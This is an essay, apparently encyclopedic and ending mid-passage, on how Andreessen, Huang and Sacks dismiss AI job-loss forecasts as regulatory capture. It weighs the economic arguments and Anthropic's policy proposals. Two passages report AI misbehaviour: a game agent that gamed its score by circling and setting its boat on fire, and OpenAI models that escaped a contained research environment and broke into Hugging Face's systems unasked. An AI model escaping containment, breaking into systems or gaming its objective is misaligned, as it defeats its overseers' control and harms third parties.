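# The dismissal of AI job-loss fears as regulatory capture by accelerationists and the Trump administration

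## Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay and its two arguments

Since 2023 Americans have argued over whether artificial intelligence (AI) will put large numbers of people out of work. Some of the loudest warnings come from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Those who dismiss such warnings include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI. Commentators often call them accelerationists because they want companies to build and spread AI quickly under few restrictions, though not all of them call themselves that.

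Andreessen makes two arguments against the fear that AI will cause job losses. The first is that the forecast is wrong, because machines have always taken over work and people have always found more of it. The second is that the forecasters have a motive, because fear leads to regulation, which protects the companies that are already ahead. Neither argument implies the other, since a forecaster can benefit from the fear of job losses and still be right about them.

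Andreessen (2023) made both arguments in separate parts of a long essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He is a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI companies. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen and Casado (2023) made the same case on the firm's podcast the same month, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, and argued that the free market should decide AI's future.

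### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

The charge about motive draws on the economics of regulation. Regulatory capture occurs when firms steer the regulation that covers them so that it serves them. The classic source is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. Stigler reasoned that if a government gives an industry cash, every newcomer can claim a share, while a rule that keeps newcomers out avoids this problem. American oil refiners, for example, had obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners equally well. Stigler argued that they preferred the quotas because they would have had to split the cash with every new refinery. He concluded that any industry with enough political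 power will try to control entry.

That is too strong as a general law. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Washington deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas within about a decade of Stigler's paper, which is hard to explain if industries controlled the rules. They also note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper. Their most useful criticism for the AI dispute is that he assumed, without showing it, that whatever serves an industry must hurt the public. A safety rule could help the large AI companies and also make their products safer.

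Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how self-interested and sincere groups come to support the same regulation. Yandle ran the staff of the Federal Trade Commission at the time. In earlier government work, he had been puzzled that companies sometimes feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. His model was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it and supply the moral case, because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers like it because they profit when their legal competitors close for a day. A politician who supports the law can please both groups.

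Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added something close to a test. Bootleggers care about the details of a rule, so they would back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but never a ban on drinking it. The signs of their influence are therefore exemptions for existing firms, stricter limits for new ones, and standards that require one particular technology. Yandle's best example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, including those that burned clean coal. Both environmentalists and producers of dirty coal welcomed the requirement.

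### How Andreessen applies the theory to AI

Andreessen uses Prohibition in the 1920s as his example instead of Yandle's Sunday laws, then applies the two roles to AI. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity's existence. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and from open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and he adds that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI.

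His precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger than in 2008. Their size is weak evidence because it does not show who shaped the law. The Conversable Economist (2022), a blog, offers better support in its summary of the economist Sam Peltzman's later view of Stigler. On that account, Dodd-Frank was meant to make banks safer, but its compliance costs drove many smaller banks out of business. Such costs are an entry barrier, meaning they make it harder for new or small firms to compete, and they can arise even if the big banks did not write the law and the reformers were right about the danger. Someone who wants to keep AI open to startups can therefore take the point about compliance costs seriously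 without accepting the accusation that big firms co-opt the rules.

Andreessen says that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and promises to consider the arguments on their merits. He doesn't always keep this promise. When he discusses the fear that AI will kill everyone, he says he will question the motives of the people who hold it, and compares them to an apocalypse cult. The writer Alan Jacobs, in margin notes on a copy of the essay, observed that Andreessen never questions his own motives, although he gets richer as AI succeeds.

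In the part on jobs, Andreessen makes an economic argument and accuses nobody of wanting a cartel. He does list job loss among the fears that make up the "moral panic", and he thinks the panic as a whole feeds demands for regulation, but his bootleggers exploit fears about safety. The theory fits jobs less well because a rule that protects workers from AI, such as a tax on automation, would cut every developer's sales, whereas requiring a license to train powerful AI could protect large developers from small ones. Yandle wrote that labor, like industry, seeks protection from technological change, so the natural bootleggers behind a job-protection rule would be the workers whose jobs it saved. To show that a warning about jobs is a bid for regulatory capture, a critic has to name the rule that the warning is meant to bring about and show that it keeps competitors out.

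### The economic argument

Andreessen attributes the fear of job loss to the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, so that whatever machines do is lost to people. He argues that technology lets firms produce more with less, and competition then pushes prices down. Customers spend the money they save on other things, and this new demand creates new production and new jobs. Wages also rise, because employers pay according to marginal productivity, meaning what one more worker adds to output, and a worker with better tools adds more. As evidence, he says that people feared mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

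A small example shows what the steps can and can't establish. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units and sell them at $10 each. AI doubles each worker's output from 10 units to 20, and the price halves to $5. (This ignores the cost of the AI and assumes customers get the whole gain.) The number of workers the industry now needs depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly unit sales respond to price. With a constant elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies unit sales by 2 to the power *e*.

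| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Customers' spending | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | $7,071 | 71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $10,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | $14,142 | 141 |

If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, cheaper goods sell so well that the industry hires 41 more people. If it is 0.5, the industry lets 29 people go, but customers also save about $2,900 that they used to spend on the industry's goods. If they spend that money on other goods, and each $100 of those sales also supports one worker, it pays for 29 new jobs. The lump-of-labor fallacy is the mistake of counting the 29 lost jobs without counting the jobs that the $2,900 supports elsewhere.

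The mechanism in this example is real, but it depends on two assumptions. The firm must pass its savings on to customers or its owners must spend them, and the displaced workers must be able to do the new jobs, wherever those are. The effect on wages is also less direct than Andreessen makes it sound. Each worker makes twice as many units, but at half the price those units still bring in $100, so paychecks don't have to grow. Workers gain because the things they buy get cheaper, which helps only those who still have a paycheck.

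The largest assumption is that people do the work the $2,900 pays for. If half of the money goes to goods that machines make without workers, 15 jobs appear instead of 29. If all of it does, no jobs appear, though customers are still better off.

### If AI can also do the new work

Andreessen considers what would happen if machines replaced all existing human labor. He predicts that productivity would soar, prices would fall to almost nothing, and entrepreneurs would found new industries and hire "as many people and AI as they could". If AI then took over that work too, he writes, "the cycle would repeat" and raise everyone to a material utopia.

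This doesn't answer the objection, because the cycle creates jobs in each round only if people get some of the new work, which is what's in dispute. Milton Friedman's line that human wants are endless, which Andreessen quotes, implies endless demand for goods but not for human labor. Someone can reject the lump-of-labor fallacy, accept that the amount of work has no limit, and still expect the part done by people to shrink.

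Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish two forces that affect the demand for labor. Displacement occurs when machines take over tasks that people did. Reinstatement occurs when the economy creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, which raises the demand for labor. Past technology worked out well for workers because reinstatement kept up with displacement, but it does not have to. Using American industry data, they attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. An AI that could learn each new task as soon as it appeared would weaken reinstatement much further.

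A stronger defense of the optimistic view comes from trade theory. Noah Smith sets it out in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it runs on computing power, or compute, which is limited at any moment. Suppose that in one hour a given amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor could produce $200. Using the compute for medicine means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so it makes more sense to use the AI for engineering and leave medicine to the human, even though the AI would be five times as productive a doctor. This is comparative advantage, which depends on how good each party is at a task relative to the other things it could be doing.

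Smith claims only that well-paid work for everyone is *possible*. Horses had a comparative advantage too, in pulling things, but it did not save them, because they needed land and human care that owners could put to better use. People and data centers both need energy and land. If more of these can always be turned into more compute, AI's owners might bid up their price until ordinary people cannot afford them. Smith therefore favors some legal limit on how much data centers may take. Although his argument supports Andreessen's, such a limit is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's wish to drive AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

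Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, formally models the hard case, in which AI can do every job given enough compute and the supply of compute keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Energy and food production are likely examples. If engineering and medicine are both bottlenecks, and AI does all the engineering while people do all the medicine, engineering keeps expanding and medicine does not. Eventually an extra unit of compute does more good in medicine, so AI moves into medicine as well. The division of labor in Smith's example therefore does not last for any bottleneck work, although people may keep some other work, such as crafts or hospitality, to themselves.

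People still earn something, because their work saves compute that has other uses. But no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, so wages can't rise above that cost. If there are 100 workers and one unit of compute can replace each of them, labor receives half of all income when the economy has 100 units of compute and 1 percent when it has 9,900, at the same wage per worker. In the long run of Restrepo's model, average wages are higher than before such an AI existed, while labor's share of income falls toward zero.

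That result supports about half of Andreessen's argument. In the model, which looks only at the long run and lets wages adjust until everyone finds work, work does not disappear and pay does not collapse. But pay stops rising with the economy, and his "perpetual upward cycle" of growth and wages requires it to rise. His answer on inequality, that companies get rich by selling to everyone, doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns who can buy AI, not who receives the income from it. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Some readers might dismiss the paper for that reason, but his affiliation doesn't show whether the proof is correct.

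### The firm's restatement in 2026

In May 2026 George (2026), a partner at Andreessen's firm, made the case again in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*. He credits Andreessen in a footnote and says that it was time for a refresh. Fortune (2026) described the essay as the fullest version yet of an argument that the firm's founders had been making for months. Ben Horowitz, the other founder, had argued more simply that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 and the catastrophe hasn't come. That is a fair reply to anyone who predicted it for 2015, but it is weak evidence about systems that can do far more than those of 2012.

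George adds the example of farming, which employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent by 2017, as workers moved into factories, shops, hospitals and offices. He also notes that after the spreadsheet arrived, the country lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. His third example is travel agencies, which now employ about half as many people as in 2000, though the pay of those who stayed has risen from 87 to 99 percent of the average. George says the others found work elsewhere, citing the share of Americans with jobs, which has barely changed after adjusting for aging. That is good evidence that travel websites did not cause mass unemployment, but it doesn't show whether a particular travel agent found other work or what it paid.

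He also concedes more than Andreessen did. He accepts that some jobs will vanish and some transitions will be painful, and he supports retraining. In a footnote he admits that demand for some goods runs out, since a person can use only so many smartphones. This corresponds to the row of the table with an elasticity of 0.5. He replies that demand for thinking is nowhere near its limit. That is very likely true, but he also agrees with his opponents that the price of machine thinking is collapsing, so machines could meet that demand too.

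His stronger addition is the distinction between substitution, where AI does a job instead of a person, and augmentation, where it makes the person more productive. A programmer who gets twice as much done with AI may be worth more to an employer than before. Augmentation gives a reason why people would get the new work, which the repeating cycle lacked. That reason holds as long as the work needs both the person and the machine. In Restrepo's model, more compute makes human skill more valuable until AI can do everything. After that, the contributions of compute and human skill simply add together, and more compute doesn't benefit the worker. George reads the employment data up to early 2026 as showing almost no net effect so far, which fits a period of augmentation but doesn't indicate how long it will last.

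George sets out to refute the idea of permanent unemployment across the whole economy. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs is narrower and could come true without permanent mass unemployment. George says little about motive beyond calling the apocalypse story "unhelpful marketing", which is a different accusation from the one Andreessen made in 2023. A company that exaggerates what its product can do may hope to impress customers and investors, and it can profit from that without any new regulation.

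## Jensen Huang's dispute with Dario Amodei over jobs

Amodei made his forecast in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on May 28, 2025. He said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

The top of the forecast's range, 20 percent unemployment, probably requires heavy job losses above the entry level too. American unemployment was then about 4 percent. Even if nobody who lost an entry-level white-collar job found other work, eliminating half of those jobs would bring unemployment to 10 percent only if they had made up 12 percent of the labor force, and to 20 percent only if they had made up 32 percent. Axios described entry-level jobs as the most threatened, not as the only ones at risk.

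Amodei asked governments for fairly little. He wanted them and the AI companies to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming, and said that "the first step is warn". He expected the eventual response to include taxes on people like him and perhaps on AI companies in particular. He suggested a "token tax", named after the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. The government would take perhaps 3 percent of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, and redistribute it. He pointed out that this was not in his economic interest. Axios did not report him asking for a license or any other limit on who may build AI.

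### Huang's answer in Paris

Two weeks later, on June 11, a questioner at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris asked Huang about the forecast. Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says and gave three examples, which Nolan (2025) quoted in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*. According to Huang, Amodei thinks that AI is "so scary that only they should do it", meaning Anthropic, that it is too expensive for anyone else to build, and that it will put everyone out of work, "which explains why they should be the only company building it".

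With that last point, Huang treats a forecast about jobs as evidence that Amodei wants to exclude competitors. He also exaggerates the forecast, which was about half of entry-level office jobs, not everyone's job. The reasoning he attributes to Amodei makes little sense. If AI is dangerous, there is at least an argument for letting only careful companies build it, but job loss doesn't support that argument, because a paralegal replaced by Anthropic's model is no better off than one replaced by a competitor's.

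Anthropic replied that Amodei "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI". It said he had called for a national transparency standard for AI developers, including Anthropic, and stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs. The quoted denial concerns who *can* build AI safely, whereas Huang's claim was about who *should* build it. Amodei addressed Huang's claim more directly on a podcast on July 30, where he called it an "outrageous lie" that he wants to control the industry. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported the remark and Nvidia's response, which accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Nvidia's statement did not name a particular rule or mention jobs.

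### The disagreement about employment

Huang made a separate claim in Paris that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He said that AI will change every job, that some will become obsolete and many new ones will appear, and that "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people". According to *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), he added the next month that productivity gains turn into job losses "if the world runs out of ideas", and that productivity and employment have grown together for 300 years.

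"Whenever" is too strong, as the decline of farm work shows, although the people who left farming did find jobs elsewhere in the economy. Like Andreessen's argument about the lump-of-labor fallacy, the condition about ideas doesn't account for the possibility that machines might do the new work.

Amodei took up this argument in January 2026, in a long essay on AI's risks. There is no fixed lump of labor, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees, and he accepts that past workers recovered from new machines. He would "bet pretty strongly against" a repeat, for four reasons:

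- AI is improving faster than people can retrain.
- It covers so many mental skills that a junior lawyer could not escape into finance or consulting, because AI would reach those fields at the same time. It would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared.
- Within each field it is advancing from weaker workers to stronger ones, so the people it displaces may have lower ability in common, which retraining can't easily change.
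- Developers look for the gaps in what a model can do and train the next one to fill them, which shrinks the part of each job left to people.

Amodei acknowledges that speed alone would only make the transition painful. His better answers to Huang are that AI would have a broad range of skills and would fill the gaps in them, because both give reason to doubt that people will get the new work. But these are predictions about future systems, and Huang can reasonably say that nobody has yet seen them come true.

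Huang and Amodei are closer than their tone suggests. Huang expects some jobs to become obsolete and many others to appear, which could happen even if half of entry-level office jobs vanish, as Amodei warns they might. They disagree about whether the new jobs will come soon enough, and suit enough people, to keep unemployment below 10 percent.

### Whether Amodei's remedies would keep rivals out

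If Amodei warns about job losses to shut out Anthropic's competitors, the remedies he proposes should hinder other developers. He and Anthropic have now proposed enough remedies to test this. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) collected ideas from outside economists that the company thought worth studying but did not endorse. Amodei's January essay called for better data on job losses and for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* added wage insurance and, if demand for labor falls permanently, a universal basic income. Anthropic (2026) published a fuller economic framework alongside it.

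| Remedy | Date | Would it keep rivals out? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of about 3 percent on revenue from AI use | May 2025 | No, Anthropic would pay in proportion to its sales |
| Tax on computing hardware | October 2025, for study | Not especially, it raises every developer's costs |
| Tax on the AI revenue of firms with a very high market value | October 2025, for study | No, it spares small firms |
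| Duty on AI companies to report how customers use AI and how this affects workers | June 2026 | A little, if small firms face the same paperwork |
| Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who move to a worse-paid job | June 2026 | No, the government pays workers |
| Basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains | June 2026 | No |
| Rules on how fast firms may displace workers | June 2026, if unemployment nears 10 percent | Possibly, depending on the design |

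The token tax might even help Anthropic's competitors. Someone who runs a downloaded open model on their own machines pays no AI company, so there is no revenue to tax, and Anthropic's models become more expensive by comparison. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Nvidia's accusation about open source.

Anthropic's rules on displacement come closest to a restriction. Anthropic says they must apply uniformly, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to competitors. A limit on layoffs would cut sales for every AI developer. If officials had to approve particular AI products for use, that could favor established products, but Anthropic hasn't specified how its rules would work.

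Some of the other proposals do serve the industry. Anthropic wants every American to have a savings account that could hold stakes in AI companies, which might bring those companies new investors. Its October list also included faster permits for data centers. But both proposals would help Anthropic's competitors too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, Anthropic also offered to help fund its recommendations and committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship program.

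Another part of Amodei's June essay contains the proposal most likely to burden smaller rivals. He wants independent testers to examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and he wants the government to be able to block dangerous ones. He bases this on the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI and the automation of AI research, not on job loss. He made the proposal a year after Huang's remarks in Paris. In 2025 Anthropic was asking developers for disclosure, a much lighter requirement.

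Huang's charge still holds in a weaker form, since fear about jobs may make people more willing to accept regulation of every kind. Amodei himself lists early economic disruption and the public backlash among the reasons policymakers are "unusually open" to acting. But an accurate warning about jobs would also make people more willing to accept regulation.

### Nvidia's interest

Huang also has a stake in the argument. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that he can sell more chips as AI grows and faces fewer restrictions. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist about technology. An industry with only one AI developer would hurt Nvidia by leaving it dependent on a single large customer.

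The two companies also have a more direct conflict over China. Kantrowitz reports in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that Huang publicly rebuked Amodei in 2025 for supporting export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Amodei has since compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, in his January essay, and asked for tighter controls in June. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales, so Huang has a reason unrelated to jobs to want Amodei discredited.

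Export controls are also the policy Amodei supports that most clearly holds back competitors, since Chinese developers need the chips to catch up with Anthropic. He defends the controls on national security grounds. They would give a critic a better starting point than the jobs forecast for showing that Anthropic profits from the rules it supports.

### The dispute in 2026

Amodei repeated the forecast in his January essay, again giving a period of one to five years, while agreeing that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. Counted from May 2025, that period ends in May 2030, but he didn't say whether the later statement moves the deadline. If the deadline moved each time he repeated the forecast, the forecast could never be proved wrong.

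In early May Amodei sounded more hopeful. He said at an event in New York that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them ten times as productive. This was mostly a change of emphasis, although *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented it as a change of story. Amodei's January essay used the same arithmetic to describe the stage before machines do nearly everything, and in New York he again warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies. By June he was writing that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

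Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, revised his view more clearly. He said in May that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reported this alongside a speech the same week by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who said AI might well displace human labor on a very large scale. Altman was describing the pace so far, and Amodei's deadline is still years away.

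OpenAI, like Anthropic, has pressed Washington to take the risks of the most advanced AI systems seriously, and critics say both campaigns could entrench the two companies. But OpenAI has also played down job losses, which suggests that a developer seeking favorable safety rules doesn't need to warn about jobs. Anthropic's own message has not been consistently frightening. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* that the company's head of economics wrote in July that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment.

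Critics also called Amodei's warnings "doom marketing". He responded in a Bloomberg interview, quoted in June in The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). He said he discusses remedies in every interview, but people see only three-second clips on social media. He added that "no doom is coming", though he was as worried as before. His complaint about the clips is fair, but it doesn't refute the charge. Telling employers that a product can do the work of half their junior staff is good advertising, even when remedies come with it, and Amodei gave the original Axios interview after a day on stage promoting his company's models. However, his warnings also included a proposal to tax the product, which would be unusual in advertising.

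Huang's remarks in 2026 covered several subjects, and his accusations varied. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (Ma, 2026) reported in May on an interview in which he called it "ridiculous" to claim that AI threatens human existence, will destroy democracy or will eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He said that chief executives who make such predictions develop a "God complex" and come to think they know everything. He was accusing them of arrogance in their predictions about both jobs and extinction, but he also said in the interview that the people giving the warnings were trying to be helpful.

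In July Huang told Axios (2026) that it was "complete nonsense" that AI will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. Amodei had predicted neither, and his jobs forecast covers only entry-level white-collar work. Huang also said that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage", which Axios took as a comment on safety concerns. In September he suggested that the cybersecurity industry was stirring up fear because it had products to sell.

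His harshest remark about motive came later that month on CBS. He said people who stir up fear about the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he didn't know what those were. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) shows that he meant extinction, not jobs. Huang then said that AI companies want relief from existing laws. That is consistent with his July remark only if the companies want a mild new law that would shield them from the old ones. He did not repeat in any of these statements the link he had drawn in Paris between job loss and a single permitted developer.

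Huang did keep saying that warnings about jobs do harm. In May he worried that they would put graduates off software engineering when the country needs more engineers than ever. He distinguished the task of writing code, which AI can take over, from the purpose of the job, which is to solve problems, and said that the world needs vastly more code than people now write. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September he told the podcast host Ezra Klein that alarm about job prospects could keep young people out of college. The title comes from Huang's reply to estimates of the odds of catastrophe. His worry about students is reasonable, but it assumes that the jobs will be there when they graduate. If Amodei is right, students benefit from hearing the warning in time.

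## David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

David Sacks brought the dismissal of AI job-loss fears into the White House. He is a venture capitalist who founded Craft Ventures and co-hosts the All-In podcast, and until March 2026 he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, or "AI czar". In May 2025 he responded directly to Amodei's forecast and tied fears about jobs to a desire for regulation. His best-known attack on Anthropic, in October 2025, did not mention jobs.

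### The podcast of May 2025

On May 31, three days after Axios published the forecast, Sacks and his co-hosts discussed it in the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. Sacks began by conceding that widespread job loss was a legitimate worry, but said people were hyping it to a level "there's simply no evidence for". He thought such a specific forecast was unknowable and looked like an attempt to grab headlines.

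Sacks also misstated Amodei's forecast. He described it as a loss of 50 percent of white-collar jobs within two years, and later as 20 percent of the workforce unemployed in two years. Amodei had said half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs over one to five years, which is a smaller and slower loss. But Sacks's complaint about false precision also applies to the real forecast, since Amodei offered no calculation to support it.

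Sacks then attributed the hype about the danger to an agenda of "global AI governance", meaning national and then international control over AI and the chips it runs on. He traced that agenda to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety. He pointed out that a leading figure in that funding is married to Amodei's sister, an Anthropic co-founder, and that Anthropic had hired officials who worked on AI under President Biden. He said the scare was first about bioweapons, then about superintelligence, and "now it's the job loss", and that frightened people ask the government for help.

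Chamath Palihapitiya, another co-host, said Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with "key fundraising moments". Sacks replied that he thought Anthropic's people always believed what they said, though they might time their press releases for the fundraising. In Yandle's terms, Sacks saw them as Baptists with a political program, while Palihapitiya saw them as bootleggers.

The fundraising theory is hard to test because Anthropic raises money so often that almost any statement it makes will be close to a funding round. It had recently closed one when Amodei spoke to Axios. Palihapitiya agreed with part of the forecast. He said AI let existing staff do the work that new graduates used to do, which would make for "a tough job market for new grads" at established companies.

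A different weakness in Sacks's theory is that he named no rule that fear of job loss was supposed to bring about. The regulations he named were Biden's executive order on AI and a rule on chip exports. Both were older than Amodei's forecast, and the Trump administration had already dropped them. Sacks said the government would have to react if widespread disruption came, but he called giving it more power beforehand a "total power grab". Waiting for evidence is a defensible policy, but Amodei had mostly asked for warnings and a small tax.

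### Sacks's reasons for expecting no wave of unemployment

On the podcast, Sacks argued that few jobs consist of a single task. A salesperson talks to prospects, negotiates contracts, helps customers after the sale and reports back on the product. AI can automate parts of this work, but replacing the whole job is hard. He made exceptions for drivers and basic customer support.

He also borrowed an argument from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that AI powerful enough to displace 10 to 20 percent of knowledge workers would also make the economy grow by something like 10 percent a year. Sacks doubted that such growth was coming. But AI could displace workers without it. If AI took over the work of one office worker in ten and none of those people found another job, the economy could produce the same amount with fewer workers. The extra growth comes when displaced workers go on to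 produce something else, as Sacks expects. Slow growth would therefore not rule out the job losses Amodei fears.

In June Sacks told an Amazon conference in Washington that he expected no "giant wave of unemployment" and thought AI could lift growth to 4 or 5 percent. Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a 'giant wave'* reported that he attributed the opposite view to a "doomer cult".

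His fullest case came in a post on X in August 2025, while he was still AI czar. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, quotes him as writing that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself", AGI being artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Sacks gave four reasons for optimism about AI:

- Five American companies were competing hard, and their best models performed about equally well.
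- Open models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost.
- General models would leave plenty of room for startups to build specialized products on top of them.
- Models needed people to supply context, prompt them heavily and check the results, and were "still at zero" when it came to setting their own objectives.

The first two reasons have held up fairly well. Several companies still compete near the frontier in late 2026, and American startups build products on open models. But both are reasons to doubt that one company or model will take over, which is a different fear from job loss. An employer can replace staff with the second-best model as easily as with the best, and a cheap open model makes doing so more tempting. The third reason is relevant to jobs because startups hire people, but it doesn't indicate how many.

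The fourth matters most for jobs. It fairly described how most people used AI in August 2025, but it is now out of date. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so each person can supervise much more work. As for objectives, Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks Says Anthropic's Dario Amodei Wants a 'DMV for AI'*, notes that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a research environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, though nobody had asked them to. "Zero" is therefore no longer accurate, although the incident doesn't show that a model could run a sales department.

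Sacks also repeated a saying he liked, that people will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI better rather than to AI itself. That may be true in each case, but there would still be fewer jobs if an employer kept one accountant who uses AI and let four others go.

### The post of October 14, 2025

An essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, prompted the charge that Sacks is known for. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) is the text of a speech Clark gave at a conference in Berkeley. He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature".

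Clark argues that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and don't fully understand the result. He recalls a program that he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, which was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It learned to score more points by driving in circles and setting the boat on fire, and never finished the race. He thinks that today's models have the same problem in a subtler form, that they increasingly seem aware of what they are, and that they have begun to help write the code for their successors. He describes himself as optimistic about the technology but also "deeply afraid".

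Clark mentions jobs only in passing. He guesses that many people have bad dreams about AI, including dreams about unemployment, and suggests that anyone anxious about work should force companies like his to share economic data.

Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also reported his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" and that this was hurting startups. Sacks was referring to fear of the technology itself and to state laws on AI safety. Anyone who cites the post as an answer to the jobs forecast is combining it with the May podcast.

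One line in the essay supports Sacks's charge. Clark writes that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and so seems to recognize that fear is useful. But the policies he goes on to ask for are disclosure rules, which he wants the public to impose on his own company. He also questions other people's motives, saying that some are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool.

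Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Hoffman is a partner at Greylock, which has invested in Anthropic. Sacks responded by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, which is irrelevant to whether Anthropic was trying to keep out competitors.

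Amodei's reply was the only one with much substance. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he listed Anthropic's government contracts, said the company hired from both parties, and defended its record on particular laws. He also said that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. That is a good answer for startups that build products on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but Anthropic would lose nothing if a startup that trains a competing model failed.

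### Testing the charge against particular rules

Sacks's charge holds if Anthropic promoted or shaped a rule that hurts competitors more than it hurts Anthropic. The charge would be stronger if the rule also went further than its safety purpose requires, since nearly every safety rule burdens someone. Sacks also claims that the competitors being hurt are startups.

#### California's SB 53

Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back SB 53, which California passed in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Amodei says that it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. He slightly overstates the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must still publish a basic report on the model and notify the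 state of serious safety incidents, though few startups train models that large.

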